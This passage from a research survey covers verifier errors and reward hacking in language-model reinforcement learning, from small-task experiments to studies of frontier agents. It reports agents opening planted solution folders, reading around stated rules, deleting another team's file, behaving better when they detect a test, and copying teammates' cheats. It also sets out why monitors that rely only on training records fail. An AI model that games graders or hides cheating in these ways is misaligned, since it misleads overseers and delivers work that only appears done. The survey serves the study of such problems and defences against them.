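| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | Little harm |

The policy trained with the sufficiency verifier learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. In the first run, the verifier reward reached 0.940 on the held-out requests while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, of which three mattered, giving a precision of 0.375. Its exact reward was 0.55, but the verifier gave it a perfect score. The explanations did not get longer, so a monitor that tracked length would have missed the change.

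Rewarding only the decision failed because almost every explanation already stated the right one. All the outputs in a group therefore earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

The 15 percent noise applies to each of ten features, so about 80 percent of the lists contain at least one mistake. "Weaker learning" also understates the result, which was below the starting point.

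The language-model judge did no measurable harm in its single run. It only had to list the cited features, and a program computed the score from its list. Listing features is a much narrower job than deciding whether an answer is correct.

### How much the measurement predicts

To predict the size of the damage, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula:

loss of true reward ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that bring an update

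The paper reports β = 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The first sufficiency run updated the policy in 54.7 percent of steps, so the formula predicts a loss of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21. The actual loss was 0.20. The paper advises developers who have to choose between the two types to prefer a pessimistic verifier.

The original runs support this advice less than the two values of β suggest. The sufficiency verifier and the verifier with 15 percent noise had similar selection errors and ended at similar true rewards. The formula gives them different values of β only because the sufficiency runs reached that result in fewer updates.

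A replication with different software showed the contrast more clearly. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward by 0.083 and 0.093 in two runs, while 15 percent noise lowered it by only 0.018 and 0.012. The sufficiency verifier lowered the true reward in all ten new comparisons, which used Qwen3-4B or Phi-3.5-mini as the policy. In seven of them, the drop was more than two standard errors.

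The size of the loss did not replicate, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new runs compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for the first new run, but the actual loss was 0.084. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several technical explanations, including the numerical precision of the weights and the number of weights trained, and none accounted for the difference. The policy's initial skill mattered in one case. When they gave Phi-3.5-mini more supervised training first, its loss from the sufficiency verifier rose from 0.017 to 0.087.

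Developers can therefore use this measurement to choose between verifiers, but not to predict how much damage to expect. The result also depends on which explanations were prepared, and the weakness showed up because these included padded ones. In the small example above, without the padded explanation, the sufficiency verifier would have a selection error of zero and a slightly negative gap, and a developer would conclude that it was safe.

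A good measure of quality can also fail to reveal the problem when it is used on a different task. Arunkumar and colleagues tested the trained policies on real access rules from public software projects. The policy that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779, even though it still cited nearly everything, with a recall of 0.965 and almost the lowest precision. Padding probably lowered the score only slightly there because most of these rule sets have fewer features.

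### Testing a checker with awkward inputs

Programmers often look for bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many deliberately awkward inputs. Ray fuzzed checkers for arithmetic answers, short Python functions and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software). For each kind, Ray wrote a buggy checker and a strict one and compared their verdicts on altered outputs, such as answers that contradict themselves or programs that print the expected text without computing it. Across ten random samples, the buggy checkers accepted on average 83 percent of wrong arithmetic answers, 87 percent of wrong tool calls and 56 percent of wrong programs.

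Ray then added the missing checks one at a time. The table shows how many wrong outputs still passed after each addition.

| Checker | Check added | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | None (takes the first number it finds) | 100 of 120 |
| | Requires a marked final answer | 28 |
| | Rejects contradictory answers | 28 |
| | Allows only a tiny numerical difference | 0 |
| Tool calls | None (looks only for required fields) | 437 of 500 |
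| | Checks the tool's name | 374 |
| | Checks the values | 187 |
| | Rejects extra fields | 124 |
| | Rejects duplicate fields | 62 |
| | Rejects any surrounding text | 0 |
| Programs | None (accepts printed text) | 55 of 100 |
| | Requires the right return value | 26 |
| | Adds hidden tests | 0 |

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem because Ray designed the strict checkers and the test cases together. The intermediate rows are more useful because they show a developer which repair to make first.

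Ray also ran some of the cases through existing software. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 answers labelled wrong. In all ten, the right number appeared in the text but was not clearly marked as the final answer, so whether these are errors depends on what the task requires. A stricter program based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 test outputs, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. A checker for structured data, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it could not read any of them. A false positive rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what share of the outputs the checker could read.

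### Finding the weak tests in advance

Planted bugs are easier to find than gaps in the tests developers actually use. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang looked for these gaps in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming tasks with about three tests each. An extended version of the benchmark adds about 105 automatically generated tests per task.

Zhang's audit takes 16 programs per task from the untrained model and runs the original and extra tests on each. A task's leakiness is the share that fail the extra tests among the programs that pass the original ones. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 0.4.

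Zhang then trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks, using the original tests as the reward in one set of runs and the extra tests in another. The audit predicted well on which tasks the original tests would reward bad programs. The rank correlation between a task's leakiness and its share of undeserved rewards during training was 0.80 for the Qwen model, 0.81 for the DeepSeek model and 0.70 for the Llama model. In the Qwen runs, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs on the leaky tasks failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the other tasks.

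The undeserved rewards raised the Qwen policy's training reward by 8.4 points but did not teach it to write worse code. On new tasks, it ended only 0.2 points behind the policy trained with the extra tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed those tests rose only from 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training to 15.2 percent in the last.

Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the model was already making. Before training, all three models already produced most of the same wrong results on the worst tasks. On the task with the most undeserved rewards, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, so the policy had not settled on one trick. This is probably because each gap in the tests accepts wrong programs for only one task. A policy can put "python" or a colon into every answer, but a mistake that passes three weak tests for one function does not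 help with the next.

Longer runs with the DeepSeek and Llama models showed no growth over 800 steps. The evidence is weaker for Llama, because the test would probably have missed a rise of about four points over the whole run.

The audit also has errors. Zhang first estimated that 69 percent of the rejected programs were really wrong, then lowered the figure to 60 and then 48 percent as closer checking found more faults in the extra tests. Sixteen samples are also too few for hard tasks, where the untrained model may pass the original tests only once. Outputs from training later exposed gaps in 74 tasks that had passed the audit.

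An audit can also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one. They suspect that tests on a fixed set of outputs understate the verifier errors a policy will find, though they know of no direct measurement of this during reinforcement learning.

### From a hackable reward to actual hacking

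If an audit can miss errors, developers need to know whether the training run would reveal them. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, a substitute reward is *unhackable* if raising its average can never lower the average true reward.

A verifier's reward is unhackable if no change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. Almost no useful reward meets this standard. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer. Policy A gives correct answers half the time and rejected ones otherwise, so its verifier reward and true reward are both 0.5. Policy B always gives the accepted wrong answer, so switching from A to B raises the verifier reward to 1 and lowers the true reward to 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is possible,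 including those that choose at random, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same value. With a limited set of policies, useful unhackable rewards can exist.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the general standard "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of reward hacking needs a threshold for the true reward, below which hacking has occurred. Someone running a training job more urgently needs to know whether training will move the policy from something like A towards something like B.

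Moya and colleagues answer this for an idealised training process. They call a wrong answer that the verifier accepts an accepted error. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Accuracy, which is p(1 − q) if the verifier accepts every correct answer, changes at the rate

(1 − q) × growth of p − p × growth of q

The first part is the policy's gain from having more answers accepted, and the second is its loss as a larger share of accepted answers is wrong. If p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, and a step raises p by 0.02 and q by 0.03, the gain is 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 and the loss is 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018. Accuracy therefore falls even though the verifier reward rises.

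### When the share of errors grows

To find out when q grows, Moya and colleagues compare three directions in which training could move the policy's weights. Let g be the direction that most increases the log-probability of correct answers, h the one for accepted errors and n the one for rejected answers. The share of errors grows if and only if

(h − g) · (g − n) + q |h − g|² > 0

The dot stands for the dot product, which is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict.

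The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. Wrong answers that the verifier accepts earn the same reward as correct ones, so they influence the weights in proportion to their share. This influence can in turn increase their share.

The first term, leakage, depends on whether the changes that turn rejected answers into correct ones also turn correct answers into errors that the verifier accepts. Learning the task promotes those errors if they do, and holds them back if the two changes conflict.

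In the simulation described in the last section, each answer has a few numerical features, and only two of them matter at the start. On average, correct answers have the values (1, −1), accepted errors (1, 1) and rejected answers (0, −0.5). The differences between these averages give

h − g = (0, 2) and g − n = (1, −0.5)

leakage = 0 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = −1

hack bias = q × (0² + 2²) = 4q

The share of errors therefore grows at the start if q is above 25 percent. This fits the results, since accuracy rose throughout when q started at 10 percent but not when it started at 30 or 50 percent. At 30 percent, accuracy rose for a while because the gain from more accepted answers was still larger than the loss.

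Rejected answers affect training even though they receive no reward. With q at 30 percent, Moya and colleagues changed only the second feature of the rejected answers. When that feature was 0.5, the leakage was −3 and accuracy rose throughout. When it was −1.5, the leakage was +1 and accuracy rose briefly before starting to fall. The verifier, the policy's initial accuracy and the initial share of errors were the same in both cases, so error rates alone could not have predicted the outcome.

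The condition describes a single point in training, and its terms change as the policy learns. It also can't serve as a warning, because computing g and h requires knowing which accepted answers are correct.

### Why the training record is not enough

The proof by Moya and colleagues, mentioned in the last section, shows that even a training record containing every prompt, output, verdict and weight looks the same in a world where every accepted answer is correct and a world where some are wrong. With the same random choices, the first prompt, output and verdict are identical in both worlds, so the first update is too, and the same holds for every later step. A monitor that uses only this record and raises an alarm when there are errors will therefore also raise one when there are none.

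More data from the same verifier doesn't help, since it is the same in both worlds.

Knowing that a verifier accepts some wrong answers isn't enough to identify them. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible worlds, where every accepted answer that is right in one is wrong in the other, and vice versa. Any guess about an answer is therefore right in only one of the worlds, so a monitor errs at least half the time in one of them. The same swap shows that no update based on the record alone is guaranteed to help, because one that makes errors rarer in one world makes correct answers rarer in the other.

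The KL penalty limits how far the share of errors can move from its initial value, but not in which direction. If the policy has become more accurate during training, pulling it back towards its starting point makes it less accurate.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible definition of a correct answer, including absurd ones. Knowledge of the task can make a flaw detectable by excluding some of those definitions. When the policy of Zhao and colleagues answered nearly every question with "Thought Process:", anyone who read the outputs could see that something was wrong, because they knew from outside the record that this is not the answer to a maths problem. A monitor that reads outputs can work for the same reason if it has some knowledge of the task. It has less evidence of a flaw when the errors look like honest attempts, as the wrong MBPP programs did.

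### Which assumptions matter

Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed, that the verifier accepts every correct answer, and that training follows the exact gradient in continuous time. The growth condition depends on all of these assumptions. Real training takes separate steps based on small samples, often with extra terms such as a KL penalty, so the condition holds only approximately. If the verifier also rejects some correct answers, accuracy can fall even while accepted errors become rarer.

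The impossibility results require much weaker assumptions. Their proof works step by step, so it also covers ordinary training. The results still hold when false negatives are allowed, because this adds possible worlds without removing the two that no monitor can tell apart. The argument does not apply if developers add tests during training, but only because the new tests provide information that the old verifier did not have.

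### Correcting the policy with audits

An audit, in the sense Moya and colleagues use, reveals whether one accepted answer is really correct. They feed audits back into training:

1. Estimate the direction that would most increase the audited errors.
2. Remove the part of it that would also change how many answers the verifier accepts.
3. Move the weights the opposite way, on top of the ordinary update.

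Suppose the weights consist of two numbers. The verifier reward rises fastest in the direction (1, 0), and accepted errors increase fastest in the direction (1, 1). Step 2 leaves (0, 1). With a correction of strength 2, the update is (1, 0) − 2 × (0, 1) = (1, −2). To a first approximation, accepted errors change by 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1. Total accepted answers change by +1, so accepted correct answers change by +2. At a strength below 1, accepted errors would still grow, but more slowly than without the correction.

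The guarantee for this method holds only if audits cover all the accepted errors the policy produces and the correction stays strong enough throughout training. The share of errors then shrinks towards a limit that depends on how strongly the verifier's rewards encourage errors. In practice, a developer can audit a random quarter of accepted answers and count each error found four times. This count is correct on average, but it can be misleading for a single batch.

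Moya and colleagues tested the correction on the digit-replacement task, where the verifier checks only the last two of twelve digits. The table shows results on new prompts after 20 rounds of training, averaged over five runs. The policy was Qwen2-0.5B after supervised training on a mix of correct, copied and rejected answers. In each corrected run, every accepted answer was audited.

| Training | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
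|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 49.2% |
| GRPO | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| GRPO with audits, without step 2 | 98.9% | 0.3% |
| GRPO with audits, all three steps | 98.1% | 1.2% |

Step 2 made no useful difference here, although it helped in a simulation where the simpler correction at first reduced correct answers along with errors. With a policy that started from a different mix of examples, all three steps led to 97.2 percent correct answers with full auditing and 95.2 percent when only a quarter of accepted answers were audited. Each run produced only 320 outputs, so auditing a quarter of the accepted answers required about 80 labels at most.

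Such a small number of labels was enough partly because the test was easy. The policy had already learned to solve the task, every error involved copying the hint, and each correction was at least as large as the ordinary update. Egashira and colleagues also found that occasional training steps with a true verifier could correct a policy, but some errors needed many more of these steps.

### Where the missing truth can come from

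The successful predictions before training are consistent with the impossibility results because each compared the verifier with information from outside it. Arunkumar and colleagues had an exact reward, Ray knew which test outputs were wrong, and Zhang had a hundred extra tests per task. The audits by Moya and colleagues also use outside information, but later, when it reflects what the policy has learned to write.

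If 5 percent of the answers a verifier accepts are wrong, a random sample of 59 accepted answers has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one error. If 1 percent are wrong, the same chance requires a sample of 299. The developer has to draw new samples as the policy changes, because a clean sample doesn't measure the error rate later in training. Exploits can be very rare at first, so repeated small samples are a better use of labels than one large sample at the start.

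When no exact checker exists, a stronger model could supply the labels. Zhang gave language models programs that had passed MBPP's original tests and measured how well the models separated wrong programs from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On programs by the small DeepSeek and Llama policies, GPT-5.6 scored 0.96, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.90 and 0.89 respectively. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.62 on its own programs, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, another large model, scored 0.64 on its own.

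The two models did no better when each checked the other's programs. All four pairings of writer and checker scored between 0.59 and 0.64, so the problem does not seem to be that models overlook their own mistakes. Errors by strong models were harder to spot. This was a small exploratory test on one benchmark, but it suggests that labels from a language model are most reliable when the policy is much weaker than the model that checks it.

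## Whether results on small tasks hold for larger systems

Most of what researchers know about verifier errors in training comes from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. The policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Several central results rest on a single run or one pair of policy and judge. Frontier developers train much larger policies on long agent tasks. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the checkers used for such tasks, but no study of how errors in those checkers affect training.

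### Why exact truth is worth the artificial setting

Small tasks are hard to replace because larger ones rarely have an exact way to check whether an output is correct. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) note that most known cases of reward hacking were found after the fact in frontier systems, where controlled study is impractical. When a second judge replaces the exact check on open-ended tasks, the policy may learn to fool that judge too.

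Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), that used one judge for training and a separate "gold" judge as the reference. Policies learned to exploit training judges that did not reason, whatever the judge's size. When the training judge did reason, the policy's outputs also fooled the gold judge, and they won 89.6 percent of comparisons in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. From the scores alone, reasoning judges would have seemed to prevent this exploitation.

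### Flaws that nobody planted

Policies have exploited unplanted flaws in the same way as planted keywords, for example when they learned to send a judge nothing except "Thought Process:". This is evidence against the objection that a policy's response to a planted keyword reveals little about real verifiers, whose flaws are less tidy. Gupta and Joshi also report a case where an unplanted error grew during training. A weak judge set the reward by applying medical rubrics, and the policy gradually earned credit for more criteria. The undeserved share of this new credit rose from 39 percent to 65 percent. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

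Other natural flaws do much less harm than planted ones. For example, the gaps in MBPP's unit tests did not make the policy worse. Each gap helped the policy on only one task, while a planted keyword works on every problem, so experiments with planted keywords are closer to a worst case than to an average one.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues falls between the two kinds because they planted biases in an ordinary judge. They trained Qwen3-4B with judges based on Qwen3.5-27B, in four runs on instruction-following and four on medical questions. The policy learned to exploit the judge in six of the eight runs. It never learned to add blessings to its answers in one instruction-following run, or to use a required layout in one medical run. Wang and colleagues suspect that such outputs were too rare in those settings, and that the policy might have found them with longer training.

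The exploited biases lowered performance on tests that did not reward them. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. On the more general Arena-Hard, however, a policy trained to praise itself on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a bias. Wang and colleagues think the benchmark's own judge may reward the same habits, as the gold judge did.

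### Stronger policies and rarer triggers

A verifier's flaw does no harm if the policy never produces an output that triggers it, so small policies may make a verifier look safer than it is. Part of the difference between small and large systems is the number of attempts. The decimal-addition runs produced 128,000 answers each. A trigger that occurs once in a million outputs has about a 12 percent chance of appearing in a run of that size, but would appear about 100 times in a run with 100 million outputs.

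A model's skill at producing a feature also matters. When Wang and colleagues directly asked Qwen3-4B to write outputs with each planted feature, it succeeded in 95 to 100 percent of attempts for three of the features, but in only 66 percent for the required layout. Once the policy had begun to exploit a bias, its use of the feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps in most cases, with the layout as the exception. A larger model that could write the layout reliably would probably have exploited it faster.

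Stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. For this comparison, they used only problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once, so the stronger model's errors do not come from harder problems.

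They attribute the drop to the kind of mistakes the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge notices. A strong model may miss a case early and reason consistently after that, so its solution reads well even though the answer is wrong.

A stronger model also makes fewer mistakes, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the judge accepts more wrong answers. Suppose the weaker model solves 50 percent of the problems, the stronger one solves 85 percent, and the judge accepts 95 percent of correct solutions from either.

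| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted, out of 1,000 attempts | 475 | 808 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, out of 1,000 attempts | 160 | 125 |
| Wrong share of accepted solutions | 25% | 13% |
| J (1 minus both error rates) | 0.63 | 0.12 |

A user who filters outputs with this judge is better off with the stronger model. But the judge is much less useful for training, because J has fallen by four fifths. Its remaining errors also depend on how convincing a solution is, and a policy can learn to write more convincing solutions.

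Zhou and colleagues did not train any model against a judge, so the fall from 68 to 17 percent reflects the stronger model's ordinary mistakes. Such training could lower the figure further.

### Do better verifiers make up the difference?

Developers can upgrade the verifier along with the policy. Zhou and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were generally also better judges. The relationship was nearly linear on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, which the models solved 10 to 30 percent of the time, average accuracy on correct and incorrect mathematics solutions levelled off at about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-4o was hardly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B for filtering solutions by strong models.

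All these judges are old, and newer ones might do better, though the newer judges in Zhang's MBPP study were also reliable only on programs by much weaker models. A developer training its strongest model has no stronger one to use as the judge. This matters less when there is an answer key or the program can be run, because the judge then doesn't have to find the mistake alone.

A better judge also cannot correct flaws in the rubric it applies. In the medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the strong judge applied the rubric more accurately, but judges that did not see it still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts.

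### Fooling the judgement and tampering with the surroundings

Besides writing a convincing answer, a coding agent that can use a computer can read the hidden tests, copy a stored solution or edit the scoring program. In such cases the verifier's judgement may be sound, but the agent has obtained the answer improperly or changed what the verifier compares it with. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes hacks too subtle for a judge to catch from hacks in which the policy uses its access as an agent to get round the judge.

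Training a judge on more examples of bad answers may keep it from accepting a colon as an answer, and file permissions may keep a model from reading a folder of solutions, but neither remedy fixes the other problem.

This distinction limits how much we can infer about frontier systems from the small-task results. Nearly all the controlled experiments study how keywords, near misses or empty answers fool a verifier's judgement. Countdown-Code, where the policy could change the test files, is an exception. The evidence on frontier models is mostly about agents that access files or tools they were supposed to leave alone.

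Many tasks in real benchmarks can be hacked. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes an audit of 1,860 command-line tasks for agents. Three frontier models were told to look for hacks but were not shown the verifiers' code. They found at least one hack in 22 percent of the tasks. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, they found at least one in 47 of the 89 tasks. These figures measure how many tasks the models could hack when asked, not how often an agent would do so unprompted. The models often found several exploits for the same task, so fixing one may leave others.

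### How often frontier agents open the answer file

Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured whether agents cheat unprompted. They added a folder named "admin", containing the reference solution and the hidden tests, to the 89 tasks of a revised version of Terminal Bench. A program recorded every access to these files, so no judge had to decide whether an agent had cheated.

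They ran five models on every task with the original instructions, then with four increasingly specific warnings. The first said the environment might allow an unintended solution and told the agent to avoid it. The second mentioned an information leak, the third told the agent not to open solutions or tests, and the fourth named the folder. The table gives the percentage of runs in which an agent accessed the planted files.

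| Model | No warning | Unintended solution | Information leak | Solutions and tests | Named folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7 | 11.8 | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7 | 17.4 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5 | 15.9 | 5.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9 | 25.0 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7 | 59.8 | 52.3 | 7.0 | 16.3 |

Roth and colleagues consider the vaguest warning the most realistic, because a developer who knew about a leak would close it. Even with that warning, four of the models opened the files in 12 to 25 percent of runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often than it did with no warning. In one run where the warning named the folder, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the rule forbade reading the files but not running them.

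The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues say that a note in the folder tells agents not to explore it, but the note they print only describes what the files are for, so an agent that read the files broke no stated rule. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. But the program recorded only the planted hacks, so an agent that cheated in some other way counted as honest.

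Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, as the logic-puzzle results would suggest. But in half of the runs where an agent opened the files, it first did so in the first quarter of the run, so the files were often not a last resort.

Cheating rates from one test do not carry over to another. Roth and colleagues gave four of the models tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, and the models cheated to pass 78 to 100 percent of them. In EvilGenie, another benchmark, the same models cheated at most 2 percent of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in the folder test and least often on the contradictory tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), an earlier study with 21 text games, also found that a model's behaviour with one kind of planted hack did not predict its behaviour with another.

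### The newest models cheat less

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. December results from the security company Gray Swan look much better. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent.

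*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest cheating rates. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives rates of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8 percent.

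Gray Swan defines cheating broadly, to include crossing a boundary to reach a goal as well as tampering with the scorer. In Faisal's example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how easily these models would fool a learned judge.

Other tests of the same models give higher rates. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a cheating rate of about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and 30 percent for Opus 5.5 on an unfinished benchmark. In one environment, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same statement lowered the rate only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls these results very tentative. But if a model behaves better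 when it detects a test, a low rate on a benchmark is weaker evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

Results can also depend on how a task is worded. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra is told that it is being evaluated on its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess program in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" to the prompt that ruled out outside help, Astra did not use the program in any of five games.

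The improvement is probably still real, because a comparison on identical tasks also found one. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 tasks from its own coding work and found roughly half as many signs of serious misaligned behaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. It attributes the better alignment to changes throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Because the developers changed the grading as well as the policy, the lower rates don't show that strong policies don't exploit flawed verifiers. Based on the small-task experiments, we would expect less cheating after such a change.

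### Cheating that does not need a trigger

In the small experiments, a policy has to produce a trigger by chance before training can reinforce it. A larger model might also learn to work out what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior and that its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run were more likely to choose the behavior they had been taught the grader would reward.

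This result comes from one run of an older model, and it measures a general tendency rather than the use of any particular flaw. If the tendency is common, how often a trigger occurs before training predicts the risk poorly, because a model that read about a flaw in its grader could exploit it without ever having been rewarded for doing so.

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 percent still cheated. On a new problem with no earlier work to copy, the cheating rate was 70 percent among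 agents who had seen an accepted cheat and 32 percent among those who had not.

In Countdown-Code, training data with a small share of cheating examples had a similar effect on some models. Vaid's agents needed no training, because the example was in the text they read. A single agent's low cheating rate may therefore not hold for a group.

### Which findings have held up

The table compares the main small-task findings with the evidence from larger models or less artificial verifiers.

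| Finding on small tasks | Standing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Policies learn to exploit systematic errors | Confirmed for unplanted flaws, mostly with policies of up to 7 billion parameters | Collapse into empty replies and stock openings |
| Cheating is more common on hard tasks | Confirmed for frontier agents | Roth and colleagues |
| Examples of cheating lead to more cheating | Confirmed for examples in the prompt, not for training data | Vaid |
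| Undeserved rewards grow during training | Mixed | They grew with a weak medical judge but not with MBPP's tests |
| More reinforcement learning brings more shortcuts | Contradicted as a general rule | The lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests belong to some of the newest models |
| Conditional advantage helps predict the damage | Not tested on large policies | The closest test used a 4-billion-parameter policy |
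| Random errors mostly slow learning | Not tested on frontier models | Even small models disagree |

The contradiction in the fifth row depends on the newest models having had more reinforcement learning than earlier ones, which is likely, though their developers have not said so explicitly. It also applies only to released models, whose developers work to remove cheating. The drift of o3 towards its grader, in a run without safety training, is consistent with the original finding.

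Most of the proposed defences have not been tested on larger systems. The retrained judges that prevented collapse and the correction based on audits were both tested against a policy with half a billion parameters. The prover-verifier game has been tested on little beyond school mathematics, although the solutions it produced for a small verifier were also easier for people to check. The padding seen with the sufficiency verifier also appeared in tests on access rules from public software, but the policy was still small. Hu and colleagues propose confining what a policy learns from detected hacks to a separate set of weights, then deleting those weights. This also removed some hacks that the monitor had missed, but it too was tested only in small models.

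The largest policy in the planted-flaw experiments so far is the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model that learned to add and subtract decimals. The most direct test would be repeating them in a frontier-scale training run.
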